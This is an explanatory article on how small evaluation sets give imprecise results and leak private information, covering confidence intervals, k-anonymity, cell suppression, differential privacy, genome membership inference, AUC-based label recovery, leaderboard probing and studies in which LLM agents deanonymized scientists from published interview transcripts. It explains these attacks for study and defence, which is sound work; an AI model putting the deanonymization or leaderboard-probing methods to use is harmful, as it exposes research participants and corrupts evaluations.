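# When evaluation sets are too small to protect privacy and too small to trust

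## Why a small evaluation set is both imprecise and revealing

An evaluation set consists of records that developers keep out of a model's training and use only to measure how well the model works. Many evaluation sets hold records of real people, such as patients' scans, defendants' criminal histories, or chatbot users' conversations. These people form the cohort, and any part of the cohort for which the evaluators report a separate result, such as women over 80, is a subgroup. Published results let outsiders judge the model, but they also reveal a little about the cohort, because every figure depends on the people included. Chance and any one person's record hardly affect the figures for a cohort of a hundred thousand, but both noticeably affect the figures for a small cohort, so its size makes the results both unreliable and revealing.

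Small sets are common, partly because expert labels are expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language models, mentions a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys annotated at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Large sets also become small when someone measures how the model does on one kind of case. For a rare disease or a small minority, there may be no more people to recruit.

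Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 200 of its patients. Twenty of them belong to an ethnic minority. One of the other patients has a rare disease, which the model recognises. The model diagnoses 180 of the 200 patients correctly, including 18 of the 20 minority patients, so its measured accuracy is 90% both overall and in the minority group. The hospital wants to publish both figures, with enough detail for other hospitals to check them.

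### What 200 patients can establish, and what 20 can

The 200 patients stand in for everyone the model will diagnose later. Had a different 200 walked in that year, the model would have got a somewhat different number right. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 90% accuracy on 200 patients, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. In large samples, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. Here that is 4.2 points, giving an interval from 85.8% to 94.2%. The "95%" means that if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true accuracy. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, halving the interval's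 width requires four times as many patients.

For the group of 20, the same formula gives a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from 76.9% to 103.1%, which extends past the highest possible accuracy. The formula assumes that the possible results form a symmetric bell curve around the measured value, but the real distribution is lopsided when there are few cases and accuracy is near 100%. If the model had got all 20 right, the standard error would be zero and the interval would have no width, wrongly implying that 20 patients were enough to prove the model infallible. Bowyer and colleagues checked how often such intervals miss the true accuracy by simulating 80,000 evaluations in which they knew it, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

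An exact interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. The binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible number of right answers in n independent cases. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents the method for very small samples or very few failures. Its example is the same size as the minority group, with four defective units in a sample of 20 from a production line. The 90% interval for the defect rate runs from 7% to 40%, which extends further above the measured 20% than below it.

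For the hospital's 18 right diagnoses out of 20, the lower limit is the accuracy at which 18 or more right answers would come up only 2.5% of the time. That is the p that solves

Σ (from k = 18 to 20) C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k) = 0.025,

where C(20, k) counts the ways of choosing k patients out of 20. The solution is 68.3%. The upper limit is the accuracy at which 18 or fewer right answers would come up only 2.5% of the time, which is 98.8%. So the hospital can place the model's accuracy for minority patients somewhere between 68.3% and 98.8%, a range of 30 points against 8 for the whole cohort. Had the model got all 20 right, the range would be 83.2% to 100%. For the one patient with the rare disease it is 2.5% to 100%, which amounts to no information.

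Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval somewhat too wide in practice and prefer one that Edwin Wilson devised in 1927. For 18 out of 20 it gives 69.9% to 97.2%, so the choice between the two methods matters far less than the number of patients. A more serious worry is that the errors may not be independent. If several of the 200 records came from the same patient, or from wards that keep their records differently, the errors would cluster and the set would hold less information than 200 independent records. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the usual formula nor its standard correction for clustering reached the stated coverage in small sets.

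A confidence interval describes the accuracy that the hospital measured, while statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose the hospital decides to raise an alarm if the model makes five or more errors among the 20 minority patients, because a model with 90% accuracy would do so in only 4.3% of tests. If the true accuracy for minority patients is 80%, the model errs twice as often as it should for them, but the test has only a 37% chance of raising the alarm. At a true accuracy of 70%, the power rises to 76%.

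Researchers often report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference a study can detect with a given power, usually 80%. For the group of 20, it is a drop of about 21 points. With the same kind of test on all 200 patients, it is a drop of about 6 points.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Some failures matter more than overall accuracy. Suppose the model never dismissed a life-threatening condition as harmless in any of the 200 cases. The measured rate of this failure is zero, but the true rate may still be well above zero.

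If the true rate is p, a single case is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for series of more than 30 patients. The paper was written for surgeons who, during the first boom in keyhole surgery, were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

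For the hospital, the rule gives 3/200, or 1.5%, and the exact calculation gives 1.49%. A model that makes the dangerous error in almost three of every 200 patients could therefore still produce 200 clean cases. If the true rate were 1%, the hospital would see no failures in 13% of such tests. For the 20 minority patients, the approximation is too rough, and the exact limit is 13.9%, or about one patient in seven.

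The 5% in this calculation is a convention. A formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* lets the researcher choose another confidence level, and at 99% the limit for 200 clean cases rises to about 2.3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators expect the rule to be used when a side effect never appeared in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups by age or sex, where n is smaller and the limit is therefore higher. The same paper shows that lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about three million clean cases.

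### What outsiders can learn about the patients

More patients would solve the problem of precision, and more detail about the hospital's existing patients would partly solve it. The hospital could release one row per patient with age, sex, postcode, diagnosis and the model's answer. Other hospitals could then look for patterns in the errors and pool the rows with their own, but the table would not be anonymous even without names.

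An outsider could use a small evaluation set to learn about the people in it in several ways. Re-identification, also called identity disclosure, means linking an unnamed row to a particular person. A neighbour who knows that an 83-year-old woman from a certain village spent a week in the hospital may find only one row that fits. Attribute disclosure means learning a sensitive fact about someone, and it does not require finding their row. If four rows fit the neighbour's description and all four list the same diagnosis, the neighbour knows the woman's diagnosis. Membership disclosure means learning that a person's record is in the set. This is fairly harmless in a general hospital's cohort, but in a cohort of HIV patients it reveals the diagnosis. Attackers can sometimes infer membership from published averages alone, as happened with a genome cohort.

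In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) use a five-row table to show when anonymized data can reveal a guest's race. Each row records how many of one guest's booking requests hosts accepted, how many they rejected, and the guest's perceived race. Only one guest has one acceptance and two rejections, so anyone who knows those counts can find that guest's row and learn their perceived race, even though the table contains no names. Two other guests both have two acceptances and one rejection, but one is listed as black and the other as white. An attacker who knows those counts cannot tell which row belongs to which guest, and so does not learn either guest's race.

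Official statisticians also recognize a weaker form, inferential disclosure, in which a release lets someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than before (NIST, 2023). NIST's guidance on removing identities from government data treats identity and attribute disclosure as cases of this in which the estimate is close to certain. It also distinguishes scientific findings from breaches of confidentiality. If the hospital discovers that the model often misses strokes in women over 80, everybody learns something about the risk to any woman over 80, including women who never visited the hospital, and this is a scientific finding. A breach occurs when the inference about a woman improves because her own record went into the result.

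By this standard, the patient with the rare disease has almost no protection, because a results table with the line "rare disease: 1 patient, 1 correct" describes one person's care.

### Grouping records and hiding small numbers

The oldest remedies make people's records look alike. Under k-anonymity, every released record must match at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers, the attributes an outsider could know. In NIST's example, a table with birth year and state is 4-anonymous if every combination of the two in the table appears at least four times. To meet this requirement, a data holder merges values, for instance by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, and deletes the rows that still have too few matches.

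Suppose the hospital wants k = 5 and releases sex, minority status and age in five bands. Sex and age form ten combinations. The 180 majority patients average 18 per combination, so most combinations will have at least five. The 20 minority patients average two, so most of their combinations will have fewer than five. Using only two broad age bands would raise the minority average to five, but some combinations could still have fewer. The table can therefore show whether the model struggles with majority men in their sixties, but not with minority men of the same age. If outsiders might know about the rare disease, the hospital has to blank out the diagnosis or drop the patient, and the set can then no longer test the model on that disease.

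K-anonymity also has gaps. Five matching patients with the same diagnosis are five-anonymous, but anyone who knows that a patient is in the group learns the diagnosis, so later refinements require variety in the sensitive column. Someone also has to decide which attributes an outsider could know, and Basu and colleagues cite expert advice to count every non-sensitive attribute unless there is an explicit argument for excluding it. NIST's main objection is that releases that are each k-anonymous can fail to be k-anonymous when combined. A patient may share her age band with four others in a spring table and her postcode with four others in an autumn table, yet be the only person who fits both.

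Publishing counts instead of rows removes much of this danger, but small counts can still identify individuals, so agencies suppress them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, makes this a condition of access to its data. Its *Limited Data Set (LDS) Data Use Agreement (DUA)*, effective 11 August 2026, prohibits researchers from publishing any count of patients between 1 and 10, or any percentage from which a reader could work out such a count. CMS applies the same policy to its own public data.

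Hiding a single small count in a table is often useless, because a reader can recover it by subtracting the other counts from the total. *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), from ResDAC, the centre that assists researchers with CMS data, gives the example of a table of 2,690 patients in five age groups. Only the count for patients over 85, which is six, falls below the threshold for hiding. The researcher has to hide a second count as well or merge the two oldest groups, though a count of zero may be shown.

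The rule binds only those who use CMS data. If the invented hospital's records came from there, its results would look like this before suppression:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority patients | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| All other patients | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Whole cohort | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The hospital must withhold the 2 errors among the minority patients. It must also withhold the 18 correct results and the 90% accuracy, because a reader who knows there were 20 patients could use either to work out the 2. The same number can be found by subtracting the other patients' 18 errors from the cohort's 20, so the hospital must also withhold the results for either the other patients or the whole cohort. If it keeps the overall accuracy, it can report nothing exact about either group. It may say that the model made fewer than 11 errors among the minority patients. Because the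 hospital could have published a zero, a reader can conclude that there were between 1 and 10 errors, and that the measured accuracy was therefore between 50% and 95%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

In a group of 20, either the right answers or the wrong ones must number 10 or fewer, so the only results the hospital could print exactly are 20 out of 20 and 0 out of 20. More accurate models have to be tested on larger groups before their errors reach 11, which takes 110 patients at 90% accuracy and 220 at 95%. If many hospitals followed the rule and readers collected the published results for groups of 20, they would find a run of perfect scores.

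### Adding noise

Grouping and suppression both depend on guesses about what an outsider knows. Differential privacy is a guarantee that does without them. It applies to a procedure A that takes a data set and produces an output with some randomness in it. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

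P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1.

These factors are hard to picture, but *Differential privacy and the AUC*, a blog post on interpreting epsilon, translates them into an attacker's error rates. The attacker already knows how the model did on 199 of the hospital's patients and tries to work out from the published result whether it was right about the last one. If the attacker's false alarm and miss rates are equal, both must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε). That minimum is 47.5% at ε = 0.1, hardly better than tossing a coin, and 27% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 it is 0.7%, so the guarantee offers little protection.

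The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to protect a count. The hospital draws a random number x from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density, (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|), peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. It adds x to the true count and publishes the sum. If the true counts under D and D′ are c and c′, the densities at any published value s have the ratio e^(−ε|s − c|)/e^(−ε|s − c′|), which is at most e^(ε|c − c′|). Adding, removing or altering one patient changes any count by at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε, as the guarantee requires.

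The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or 1.4 patients at ε = 1 and 14 patients at ε = 0.1. It does not depend on the size of the group, so the noise distorts a count of 18 right answers proportionally more than a count of 18,000. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points of accuracy, assuming that the size of the group is public and only the number of right answers needs protection.

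| Patients in the group | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1 points | 71 points |
| 200 | 0.71 points | 7.1 points |
| 20,000 | 0.007 points | 0.07 points |

At ε = 1, the noise stays within three patients of the truth about 95% of the time. The published count for the minority group would therefore usually fall between 15 and 21 right answers out of 20. For the rare disease, the noise is as large as the count itself, which a NIST explainer notes is true of any group of one. The definition of differential privacy requires this, because a result that depended visibly on one patient would reveal that patient. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates a recidivism audit that addresses the sample size at which the noise overtakes ordinary sampling error.

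Differential privacy has two advantages over the older methods. First, the hospital can announce how much noise it added, so that readers can widen their intervals to match, whereas NIST warns that analysts of de-identified data often cannot tell whether the process distorted it. Second, privacy losses add up in a known way over repeated releases, whereas k-anonymity can collapse. But the losses also add up when one person appears in several counts, as an elderly woman from the minority does in those for women, the elderly and the minority. If the hospital publishes ten such overlapping counts with a total privacy budget of 1, an even split leaves 0.1 for each, and the noise on the 18 right answers has a standard deviation of 14.

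According to NIST's guidance, every method of limiting disclosure makes the results less accurate, but the loss is uneven. In the invented hospital, the 180 other patients could keep most of their detail under k-anonymity, and the noise at ε = 1 would barely affect their results. The 20 minority patients and the one with the rare disease get the strongest protection because they are the easiest to expose. The hospital also knew least about them to begin with, and protecting them removes much of the evidence on whether the model works for them. A hospital can sometimes take on that burden itself by recruiting more patients, or shift it to outside readers by asking them to trust figures they cannot check. The question for the real cases is what was lost to each protection and who bore the loss.

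## A genome cohort and a leaderboard: what published scores reveal

Geneticists once considered averages safe to publish. A genome-wide association study compares people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where a single letter varies from person to person. Many studies published how common each variant was among their participants but kept the individual genomes private. In August 2008, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that such averages could reveal who had taken part.

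### Finding one person in a pool of DNA

The researchers first asked whether, for forensic purposes, a laboratory can tell if one person's DNA is in a mixture from many people. They pooled equal amounts of DNA from 41 people in one mixture and 47 in another, and measured both pools with commercial gene chips. They also diluted the pools with DNA from 184 other people, in some cases until each original member supplied only about 0.1% of the total.

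A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, so their own frequency for it is 0%, 50% or 100%. At each SNP, the test compares this value with the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry and with the frequency in the mixture:

D = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|.

D should average about zero if the person is not in the mixture and slightly more than zero if they are, because their DNA has pulled the mixture towards their own values. The pull at any one SNP is tiny. Where a variant has a frequency of 30%, adding a person with two copies to 40 others raises the expected frequency to 31.7%, while chance typically moves the frequency in a pool of that size by 5 points. The test therefore averages D over all the SNPs and divides by the standard error.

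Homer and colleagues used 504,605 SNPs to identify every member of the large pools, diluted or not, with no false positives. A subset of 50,000 SNPs separated members from non-members equally well. In mixtures of only two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker might be able to use a relative's genome instead of the target's.

These were physical mixtures, but a published table of frequencies contains the same kind of information, and the paper concluded that summary statistics do not hide identity. The attacker needs the target's genotype at many of the same SNPs, which few people could obtain for a stranger in 2008. The attacker learns whether the target is in the study's patient group, and everyone in that group has the disease.

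The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded the same year by moving these results from open to controlled access, which requires researchers to apply, according to *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, a page from its genome institute, NHGRI. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also restricted access. The consumer genetics company 23andMe (2009) reported on its blog that major genome centres had quickly removed summary data from public view.

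### Why many weak clues add up

How much a set of averages reveals depends on how many there are and how many people they cover. Suppose a study of n people publishes m averages. To keep the algebra short, rescale every quantity so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the population, and assume that the quantities are independent of one another. Let y_j be the target's value for quantity j and a_j the published average. The attacker multiplies each pair and adds up the products:

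T = Σ (from j = 1 to m) y_j · a_j.

If the target was not in the study, y_j and a_j are unrelated. Each product then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, because that is how much an average of n people varies. The sum of m such products has mean 0 and standard deviation √(m/n).

If the target was in the study, each a_j includes the target's own contribution, y_j/n. Each product therefore includes y_j²/n, which has mean 1/n, and the m products together have mean m/n. Measured in standard deviations, membership shifts the sum by

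(m/n) / √(m/n) = √(m/n).

For a cohort of 200 people and 20 published averages, the shift is √0.1, or about 0.3 standard deviations. An attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members would correctly flag only 9% of members. With 20,000 averages, the shift is 10 standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between members and non-members would misclassify fewer than one person in a million in either group.

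A hospital that publishes a few headline scores for a diagnostic model reveals little by this route, but it reveals a great deal if it also publishes the cohort's average for thousands of laboratory values or image features. Overlap between the published figures helps protect patients' privacy. For example, 20 similar models tend to fail on the same people, so their accuracies carry less information than 20 independent averages would.

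Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, derived the same dependence on m/n for genetic data. An attacker needs about six independent SNPs per participant to detect 80% of members with a 5% false alarm rate, and about 50 to detect 99% with a false alarm rate of one in a million. In a study of 200 people, that is about 1,200 and 10,000 SNPs. Both figures assume the attacker knows the population's allele frequencies precisely. If the attacker must estimate them from a reference sample no larger than the study, the requirement doubles.

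People inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so even a chip with half a million SNPs yields only around 50,000 independent ones. At six per participant, that is enough to attack a study of up to about 8,000 people. In Visscher and Hill's simulations with 50,000 independent SNPs and known population frequencies, their test detected every member of a study of 1,000 people, but only 71% of the members of a study of 10,000.

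They also found in simulations that, with a reference sample of 100 people and a study of 1,000, the 2008 test flagged 99% of the people who were not in the study, at a setting meant to flag 5%. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, also found that false positives were more common in practice and that the right threshold was hard to set. These faults were specific to one statistic, and Visscher and Hill's own test kept false positives near 5% in the same simulations.

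Such calculations offered an alternative to withholding everything. *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, by Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, analysed the power of detection to give researchers guidelines for publishing a limited number of SNPs. In *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies is unlikely to threaten subject privacy*, Bacanu (2017) questioned whether results for ethnically uniform cohorts held for the more diverse ones in current use.

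The restriction also made research harder. An NIH workshop that reviewed the policy called summary statistics "extremely valuable" for working out which variants contribute to disease (NHGRI published its report), and journals had kept publishing them throughout. On 1 November 2018, the NIH restored unrestricted access to summary statistics from most of the studies it supports (Green, 2018, *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*). Access stayed controlled for "sensitive" studies, those with particular privacy concerns. The institution submitting the data decides whether a study is sensitive, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018).

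### Two figures that differ by one patient

An attacker who has only two figures can still learn one patient's result if the figures cover the same patients except for that one. Suppose the invented hospital reports that its model was right about 180 of 200 patients. One patient then withdraws consent, so the hospital deletes the record and updates its web page. If the model had been right about this patient, the new accuracy is 179/199, or 89.9%. If it had been wrong, the new accuracy is 180/199, or 90.5%. Anyone who knows who withdrew can therefore tell whether the model was right about that patient, without knowing anything about the other 199.

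Rounding to whole percentages would hide the answer here, since both figures become 90%. It would not help in the minority group of 20, where accuracy after one withdrawal is either 17/19 (89%) or 18/19 (95%). This differencing attack uses the same subtraction that recovers a suppressed count from a table's total, but applies it across two releases.

Differential privacy limits the attack. With a privacy budget of 1 for each release, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients, which is enough to obscure a difference of one. Hiding small cells in each table does not stop the attack, because both tables may contain only large numbers.

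### What a curve discloses about test records

Many models produce a score, and the hospital has to choose the threshold above which it treats a patient as ill. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of ill patients who score above it against the share of healthy patients who do. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

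For a small test set, the curve is a staircase. As the threshold falls, the curve moves one step up at each ill patient's score and one step right at each healthy patient's score, so the full staircase lists the diagnoses in order of score. If the hospital also publishes the thresholds, anyone who can run the model on a patient's record can look up that patient's step.

An attacker who knows only part of the test data can infer the rest from published results. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2014) describes an attacker who knows every test record except one person's diagnosis. The attacker tries both diagnoses and keeps the one that reproduces the published curve. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) describes a simulation by Matthews and Harel with 100 samples,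 in which an attacker who knew 90% of the labels recovered the rest with high accuracy.

Whitehill went further and showed that the AUC alone, a single number, can disclose an entire test set if the set is small enough. His example has four cases, which could be four patients: A scores 0.9, B 0.6, C 0.5 and D 0.4. The published AUC is 0.75. If one patient or three were ill, there would be three pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, and the AUC would be a multiple of one third. So two patients are ill, which leaves six possibilities:

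| Ill patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| A and D | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.50 |
| B and D | 0.25 |
| C and D | 0.00 |

Only one row fits, so A and C are ill and the other two are healthy. An AUC of 1 would have disclosed less, because the model would also get that score if only A were ill, or if everyone but D were ill.

Even with a larger test set, a published AUC can reveal the labels of the cases a model scores highest and lowest. In Whitehill's second example, a model reaches an AUC of 0.985 on 55 positive and 45 negative cases. These form 2,475 positive-negative pairs, and the model can have misordered at most 37 of them. If a positive case were among the seven lowest scores, at least 38 negative cases would outrank it, exceeding that limit. The seven lowest cases must therefore be negative and, by the same reasoning, the 17 highest must be positive.

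This attack requires the exact number of cases in each class, and it confirms labels the model was already confident about. For the cases it was less confident about, Whitehill proved that the number of labellings consistent with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the set. For 200 cases and an AUC of 0.9, his formula gives a minimum of 9,000 labellings.

An attacker who already knows the other records faces no such obstacle. In *Mitigating the Risks of Thresholdless Metrics in Machine Learning Evaluation*, Boyd (2014) simulated an attacker who knew every record except one and otherwise saw only the AUC. The attacker usually recovered the missing label when the AUC had many decimal places. Larger sets and coarser rounding made the attack less successful, but rounding also makes the result less precise for honest readers.

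### Repeated submissions to a leaderboard

Machine learning competitions add another risk, because contestants choose what to measure and can measure it many times. On Kaggle, which hosts such contests, contestants receive the test cases without labels and submit guesses. The public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the test set, and the rest decides the final ranking.

A contestant can run the differencing attack here by changing one guess and resubmitting. With 4,000 cases on the public leaderboard, one label changes the score by 0.00025, and Kaggle reported scores to the nearest 0.00001. A faster method, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed for questions with two possible answers, uses random guesses:

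1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n), the same expression as in the genome attack, with submissions in place of SNPs. With 200 random submissions, the vote would be about 71% correct on a set of 200 cases, but only 55% correct on a set of 4,000. The contestant has no model, so accuracy on fresh cases would be 50%.

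Blum and Hardt confirmed this in a simulation with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used for the public leaderboard. The public score became strongly biased, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The contestant therefore learns about the hidden labels, and everyone else sees a false score.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. In the worst case, the leaderboard's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the size of the test set, so an attacker gains very little from extra submissions. A version for practical use sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

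Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 test cases on the public leaderboard. It changed a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a smaller set, the Ladder would hide larger improvements. If the new model's results (right or wrong) differ from the old one's on 10% of the cases, the Ladder hides any improvement smaller than about 0.5 points with 4,000 cases, or 2.2 points with 200.

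*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when contestants have several accounts, the number of test cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also protects only the ranking, not the people in the test set. Under the practical version, if a contestant changes two guesses in their best submission and sees a better score, both changes were right, so the contestant learns two labels. The reusable holdout, a related defence, adds noise to the answers.

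Competition organisers have a simpler safeguard for the final result. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), which describes an attack using another common score, recommends judging contestants only on cases that were never used to calculate leaderboard scores. This prevents contestants from exploiting those scores to raise their final rank, but it requires dividing the test set, which is hardly practical for a hospital with 200 patients.

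### Adding noise to ROC curves and AUC

The Laplace noise described earlier is enough to protect a single accuracy figure. An ROC curve is harder to protect because one patient affects many of its points. A patient with a score of 0.8 counts at every threshold below 0.8, so a hospital that adds noise to each point separately has to divide its privacy budget among all the points.

Stoddard and colleagues developed what they describe as the first private method for ROC curves. It uses a fifth of the privacy budget to choose thresholds by finding noisy medians, so that each interval holds a similar number of records. It uses the rest to add noise to the counts, taking advantage of the fact that each point on the curve is a running total. Finally, it adjusts the curve so that it never falls, which causes no further privacy loss.

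They tested the method on 558 text messages and 684 tweets. The table gives the median area between the true and private curves over ten runs.

| Test set | Privacy budget | Plain Laplace noise | Private ROC method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 558 text messages | 1 | 0.218 | 0.023 |
| 558 text messages | 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
| 684 tweets | 1 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 684 tweets | 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.203 |

A perfect classifier scores only 0.5 above random guessing, so a curve is still usable with an error of 0.02 but not with an error of 0.2. At a privacy budget of 1, the private curves could separate clearly different classifiers. At 0.1, even several hundred records from the tweet dataset were too few.

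Boyd proved that changing one record can shift the AUC by up to 1 divided by the size of the smaller class, because each ill patient appears in an equal share of the pairs. If only 20 of the hospital's 200 patients are ill, one record can move the AUC by 0.05, ten times as much as it can move the accuracy. A test set with few ill patients therefore needs heavy noise, however many healthy people it contains.

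The hospital cannot just scale the noise to this limit, because the amount of noise would then reveal information about the number of ill patients. Boyd's method also accounts for how sensitive the AUC would be if that number were slightly different, so that the noise changes only gradually from one possible cohort to the next. Boyd, Lantz and Page presented the approach to security researchers in *Differential privacy for classifier evaluation* (2015).

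In the dissertation, Boyd tested the method on census income records and on anonymized health records from a Kaggle contest to predict who has diabetes, with between 30 and 1,000 cases in each class. With 1,000 in each, the private AUC was reasonably accurate at privacy budgets above 0.25. Results were worse for average precision, which focuses on how many of the highest-ranked cases are truly positive. With 30 positive cases, Boyd's limit on how much one record can change the score is 0.23 for average precision and 0.03 for the AUC. In the smallest sets, most private values fell outside the possible range and the method cut them off at 0 or 1, so readers would have learned almost nothing about the model.

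Later methods mostly address the case where several hospitals hold test records that they cannot pool. *DPAUC* (2022) computes a private AUC in this setting. *Privacy-preserving AUC computation in distributed machine learning with PHT-meDIC* uses cryptography to compute the exact AUC without revealing any hospital's labels to the others. This protects the records during the calculation, but once someone publishes the exact AUC, it is still open to the attacks that Whitehill and Boyd described.

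In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2025) combine encryption with noise. Each hospital sorts its patients' scores into bins and adds a small share of the noise, and a protocol reveals only the sum. The method reconstructs an ROC curve from about 100 points on the combined distribution. The error in the area under the curve is often close to 0.001, and it stays low at privacy budgets of 1 or less.

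Their proof also shows when such accuracy is lost. Ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy adds an error of 1/(n₊ε) + 1/(n₋ε), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of ill and healthy patients. With 20 ill patients, the first term is 0.05 at a privacy budget of ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.1. An error of 0.5 is as large as the difference in score between guessing and a perfect model.

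## Interviews with 125 scientists: removing names from a small group

Attackers who used genome averages and accuracy scores had to infer people's records from those summary figures. Many evaluation sets for language models consist of text, such as doctors' notes or chatbot conversations, and anyone can read the records directly if the holders publish them. The usual protection is to remove the names.

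Researchers could test that protection on a set of interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. In the 1,250 transcripts, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, asked professionals how they use AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 people in creative jobs and 125 scientists. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication.

The interview records resemble those in a text evaluation set because they are long and personal, and outsiders need the detail to learn anything from them. But nobody used them to measure how well a model works, so there was no accuracy figure that could become less precise.

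According to Anthropic (2025), 31% of the 125 scientists were physicists, chemists, chemical engineers or data scientists, and the rest came from more than 50 other disciplines. That leaves about 86 people, or fewer than two per discipline on average. Even without the interview transcripts, a table listing each scientist's discipline would break k-anonymity at k = 5 for most of those fields.

### Matching interviews to published work

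Claude began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project. Such projects are distinctive, and scientists publish them under their own names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether an AI agent (a language model that can search the web) could use the interviews to find the scientists' publications about these projects.

A language model first picked out the 24 transcripts in which the scientist discussed at least one published work. The agent then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match, giving seven interviews the highest rating. Li checked these by hand and accepted six, in which details such as the methods, results, timeline and make-up of the team matched the publication. The project in the seventh was probably still under review, and the agent had found related papers by an overlapping group of authors.

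The six matches are 25% of the interviews Li attempted and about 5% of all 125. Each links an interview to a publication, which doesn't always identify the interviewee, since a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Only a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author, points to one person. Li reports that some of the six matches were to theses or dissertations, but not how many.

Li had no list of real names to check her matches against. She asked Anthropic to verify a few, but she says the reply neither confirmed nor denied them. Even if all six matches are correct, 24 attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the 24 are treated as a sample of scientists who discuss published work, the exact 95% confidence interval is 10% to 47%.

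The study also does not show that the other 119 scientists are safe. Li expects more of them to become identifiable as they publish work that was still in progress, and each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, so trying again is easy. A match could harm participants, because some doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid.

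### A second attempt, and a larger crowd

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the experiment with their own agent on the 33 of the 125 interviews in which scientists talked about past research. The agent named a person in 11 cases and gave no name in the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct (7% of the 125) and two wrong, because those two transcripts contradicted the academic profiles of the people named. They also lacked the real names, and they write that the accuracy of neither experiment can be fully verified.

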